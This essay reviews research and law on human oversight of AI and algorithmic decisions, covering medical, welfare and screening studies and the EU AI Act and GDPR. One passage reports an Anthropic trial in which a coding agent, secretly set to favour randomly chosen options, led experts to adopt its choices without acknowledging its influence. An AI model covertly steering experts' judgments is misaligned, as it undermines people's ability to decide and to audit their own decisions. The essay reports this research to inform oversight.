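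The people who gain most from AI may also be the least able to catch its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists. Biased suggestions sharply reduced the benefit. Such a tool therefore does the most good in the hands of junior doctors, but hospitals should have someone else check for its errors.

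Warnings can help if they are specific to the case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, which showed how accurate three other companies' models judged the advice to be. These doctors scored significantly higher than the others.

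This result is encouraging, but the test made errors unusually easy for the warning to catch. The researchers had inserted the errors into one model's advice, so the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. In ordinary use, models from different companies often fail on the same question, and the light could then be green for a wrong answer.

### Algorithm aversion

People also reject good advice from algorithms, a tendency that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, because they had seen it make mistakes, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

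Doctors may have ignored good advice from a language model in a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Fifty doctors each worked on up to six written cases. Half had access to the model, and half had only conventional resources. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

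Aversion is only one possible explanation. Some of the doctors may not have known how to question the model, which gives poorer answers when asked about only part of a case than when given all of it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later randomised trial of GPT-4 did find a modest improvement, and that training in how to use AI may increase the gains.

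In the formula, automation bias lowers *d* and aversion raises *f*. The same reviewer can show both, as did the radiologists who followed most of the wrong suggestions and departed from a fifth of the right ones. Reviewers need a way to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. Telling them to be more sceptical may raise both *d* and *f*, so it can make an accurate system's results worse.

### Why some reviewers do better

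Time sets an upper limit on *d*. Suppose an official has an eight-hour day and 100 files to approve, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. She can check 24 files and has to sign the rest unread. If she catches 80% of the errors in the files she checks, her overall catch rate is 19%. Her agency could raise that figure by giving her fewer files, or by choosing the 24 most doubtful files for her to check, if it can identify them.

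Rare errors are also hard to catch. If a system is wrong once in 200 cases, a reviewer who sees 40 cases a day encounters about one error a week. After long runs of correct outputs, people learn to see checking as wasted effort, so *d* may fall as the software improves. People are also poor at predicting how they will respond to an error. In one flight simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine shut it down, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would not.

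Airport security partly addresses this problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that staff check. An agency could similarly plant files with known errors, which would make errors less rare and let the agency measure *d*. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%. The agency could measure *f* by planting correct outputs and counting how many the reviewers overturn.

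After a visible failure, reviewers' trust in the system drops sharply and recovers slowly. In the meantime, they may overturn good outputs.

Independent information probably matters most, because a reviewer who has only the software's own record cannot discover that the record is wrong. It also helps if the reviewer writes down her own view before seeing the output, because a disagreement then prompts a second look at both. The UK benefits department goes further by hiding the risk rating from its officials, but they then cannot use it to decide where to look hardest.

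Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. If agreeing takes one click and an override takes a written justification and a manager's approval, a busy reviewer will usually agree. naviHealth's staff reportedly risked their jobs if they strayed from the software's forecasts. But making overrides somewhat harder is sensible when a system is very accurate, because it also discourages bad ones. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues would have done better with fewer overrides.

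### Reviewers who did well

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault caused the county's risk tool to show wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's history themselves, advantages that reviewers often lack.

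A later study of the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), compared the workers' choices with what the tool alone would have done. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children were screened in for investigation was 9% under the workers and would have been 20% under the tool alone. The smaller gap shows that the workers were using their own judgement, but it does not prove that their decisions were more accurate.

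Doctors can catch a language model's hallucinations too. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical model from Google. The cardiologists reported that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations. They usually spotted these, and AMIE corrected itself when they questioned it about one. Their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. Because the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, it may leave out hallucinations that they believed.

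The largest successes are in breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard screening, with 44% fewer readings and a similar rate of false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. Without that result, the higher detection rate could have just meant that screening with AI found more harmless cancers.

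In PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women, software checked radiologists' judgments, reversing the usual roles. If a radiologist judged a scan to be clear but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Because the radiologist had committed to an opinion before the alert, the software had less chance to bias it. These second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

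Screening also has a safeguard that a benefits office may lack. A woman with a suspicious scan gets further tests before anyone treats her, so most false alarms lead to an anxious wait and, at worst, a biopsy. But detection software doesn't help every reader. In a study of older software described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the six most skilled of 50 professional mammogram readers became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it.

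### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may also become less skilled once AI does much of the work. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for bowel growths that could become cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but still did some examinations without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared those examinations with ones done before the clinics had AI. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

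A few months of AI use may have affected even these 19 highly experienced doctors. But the study compared two periods, and the patients or workload could have changed between them. The size of the drop is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The findings are a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but they don't establish how fast skills fade or whether they come back.

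If the effect is real, a measurement of *d* at launch will be too optimistic a year later. The effect also matters for any plan that relies on people to take over when the software fails. A clinic can test for it by doing a random share of examinations without AI, as the Polish clinics did. This may also help preserve the skill.

### When neither answer is wrong

An expert can catch an error only if there is one. Many choices have more than one defensible answer, such as how to measure illness or which patients to compare. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert still makes these choices when an AI agent does the routine work. The company's researchers tested this in a randomised trial, which Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

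Fifty specialists in measuring cause and effect used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end an advice service for farms. The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. Unknown to the specialists, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

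Specialists chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Zhang and Coston report that the figure was 92% for the choice of outcome measure. Some of this agreement came from specialists who had no view of their own to give up. In 39% of the choices, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when specialists had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed, compared with about 7% if it agreed.

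The specialists' explanations rarely revealed this influence. In them, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. An auditor reading their reports would have seen what looked like a reasoned human decision. The Transmitter describes a similar result without AI. Estate agents valued houses closer to asking prices that researchers had manipulated, then largely denied that the prices had influenced them.

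The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's direct push towards expanding or ending the service shifted the answer by 17 percentage points, which could be chance. However, in an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips about method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that whoever decides the intermediate steps can determine much of the result.

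Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The trial used one task and invented data, and the specialists were new to farming. The agent was also instructed to promote one side, unlike an ordinary agent. But an agent without such instructions made the same five choices in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. If many agencies use the same agent, their analyses may agree because they all reflect its usual choices. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, relays the researchers' warning about such false consensus.

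The same report still gives a good reason to use the agent. Only 6% of the analyses done with it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without AI, and the typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65. That comparison was small and not randomised, but the gap is large. Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial therefore supports using an agent to avoid errors, provided the expert chooses what to measure before consulting it about that choice. The researchers also suggest that an agent could present the best case for each option.

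### Ben Green's criticism

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. He also concluded that the policies do harm, because an agency can use the presence of an official to justify a faulty tool and blame the official when something goes wrong.

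Green wants the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show with evidence that its planned form of oversight works. He wants the public or its representatives to be able to review both the justification and the evidence before the agency uses the tool. He does not propose removing the official and letting the software decide.

The results from Allegheny County's call workers, the cardiologists and the breast screening trials count against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. They show that review can work when people have independent information and the software has a well-chosen role. They do not justify a policy that simply requires a signature. In most of these cases, we know that review worked only from measuring the results, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

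Defenders of oversight rules can also argue that the rules serve purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses her income may reasonably want a person to hear her explanation and answer for the decision, even if that person is right no more often than the software. This is a strong argument for a hearing, but it gives much less support to review by an official who approves 100 files a day and never speaks to the people affected.

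A more practical objection is that agencies might automate everything if oversight rules ended. Even a reviewer who catches 20% of wrongful refusals helps some people. Whether to keep that reviewer depends on *f* and on the relative harm of the two errors, which an agency can estimate. Green's demand for evidence, like the burden of proof that Wang and colleagues place on developers, makes the most sense for tools that can take away someone's liberty or income.

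### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used to decide on benefits, credit, job applications and asylum claims. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

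The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces from street cameras. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control. The second check helps less if both people see the same blurred picture and the same high-confidence match. Two people who each catch 40% of errors will together catch 64% if they make mistakes independently, but still only 40% if they always miss the same errors.

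Article 14 addresses several causes of bad review, especially lack of authority. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or limit how many cases they may handle. Awareness of automation bias is weak protection by itself, judging by the doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course.

These duties do not apply yet. For uses such as benefits and credit, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

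Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

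European data protection regulators say that an organisation cannot escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Their guidance requires human involvement to be meaningful and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar test to Uber, which had used software to detect suspected fraud and then closed drivers' accounts. The court found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic.

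The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank, not the bureau, had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to answer for the score, since the bureau would say it had not made the decision and the bank would not know how the score worked.

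According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The ruling set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong. An agency can measure its own reliance by counting how often its officials depart from a score and checking whether they were right to do so.
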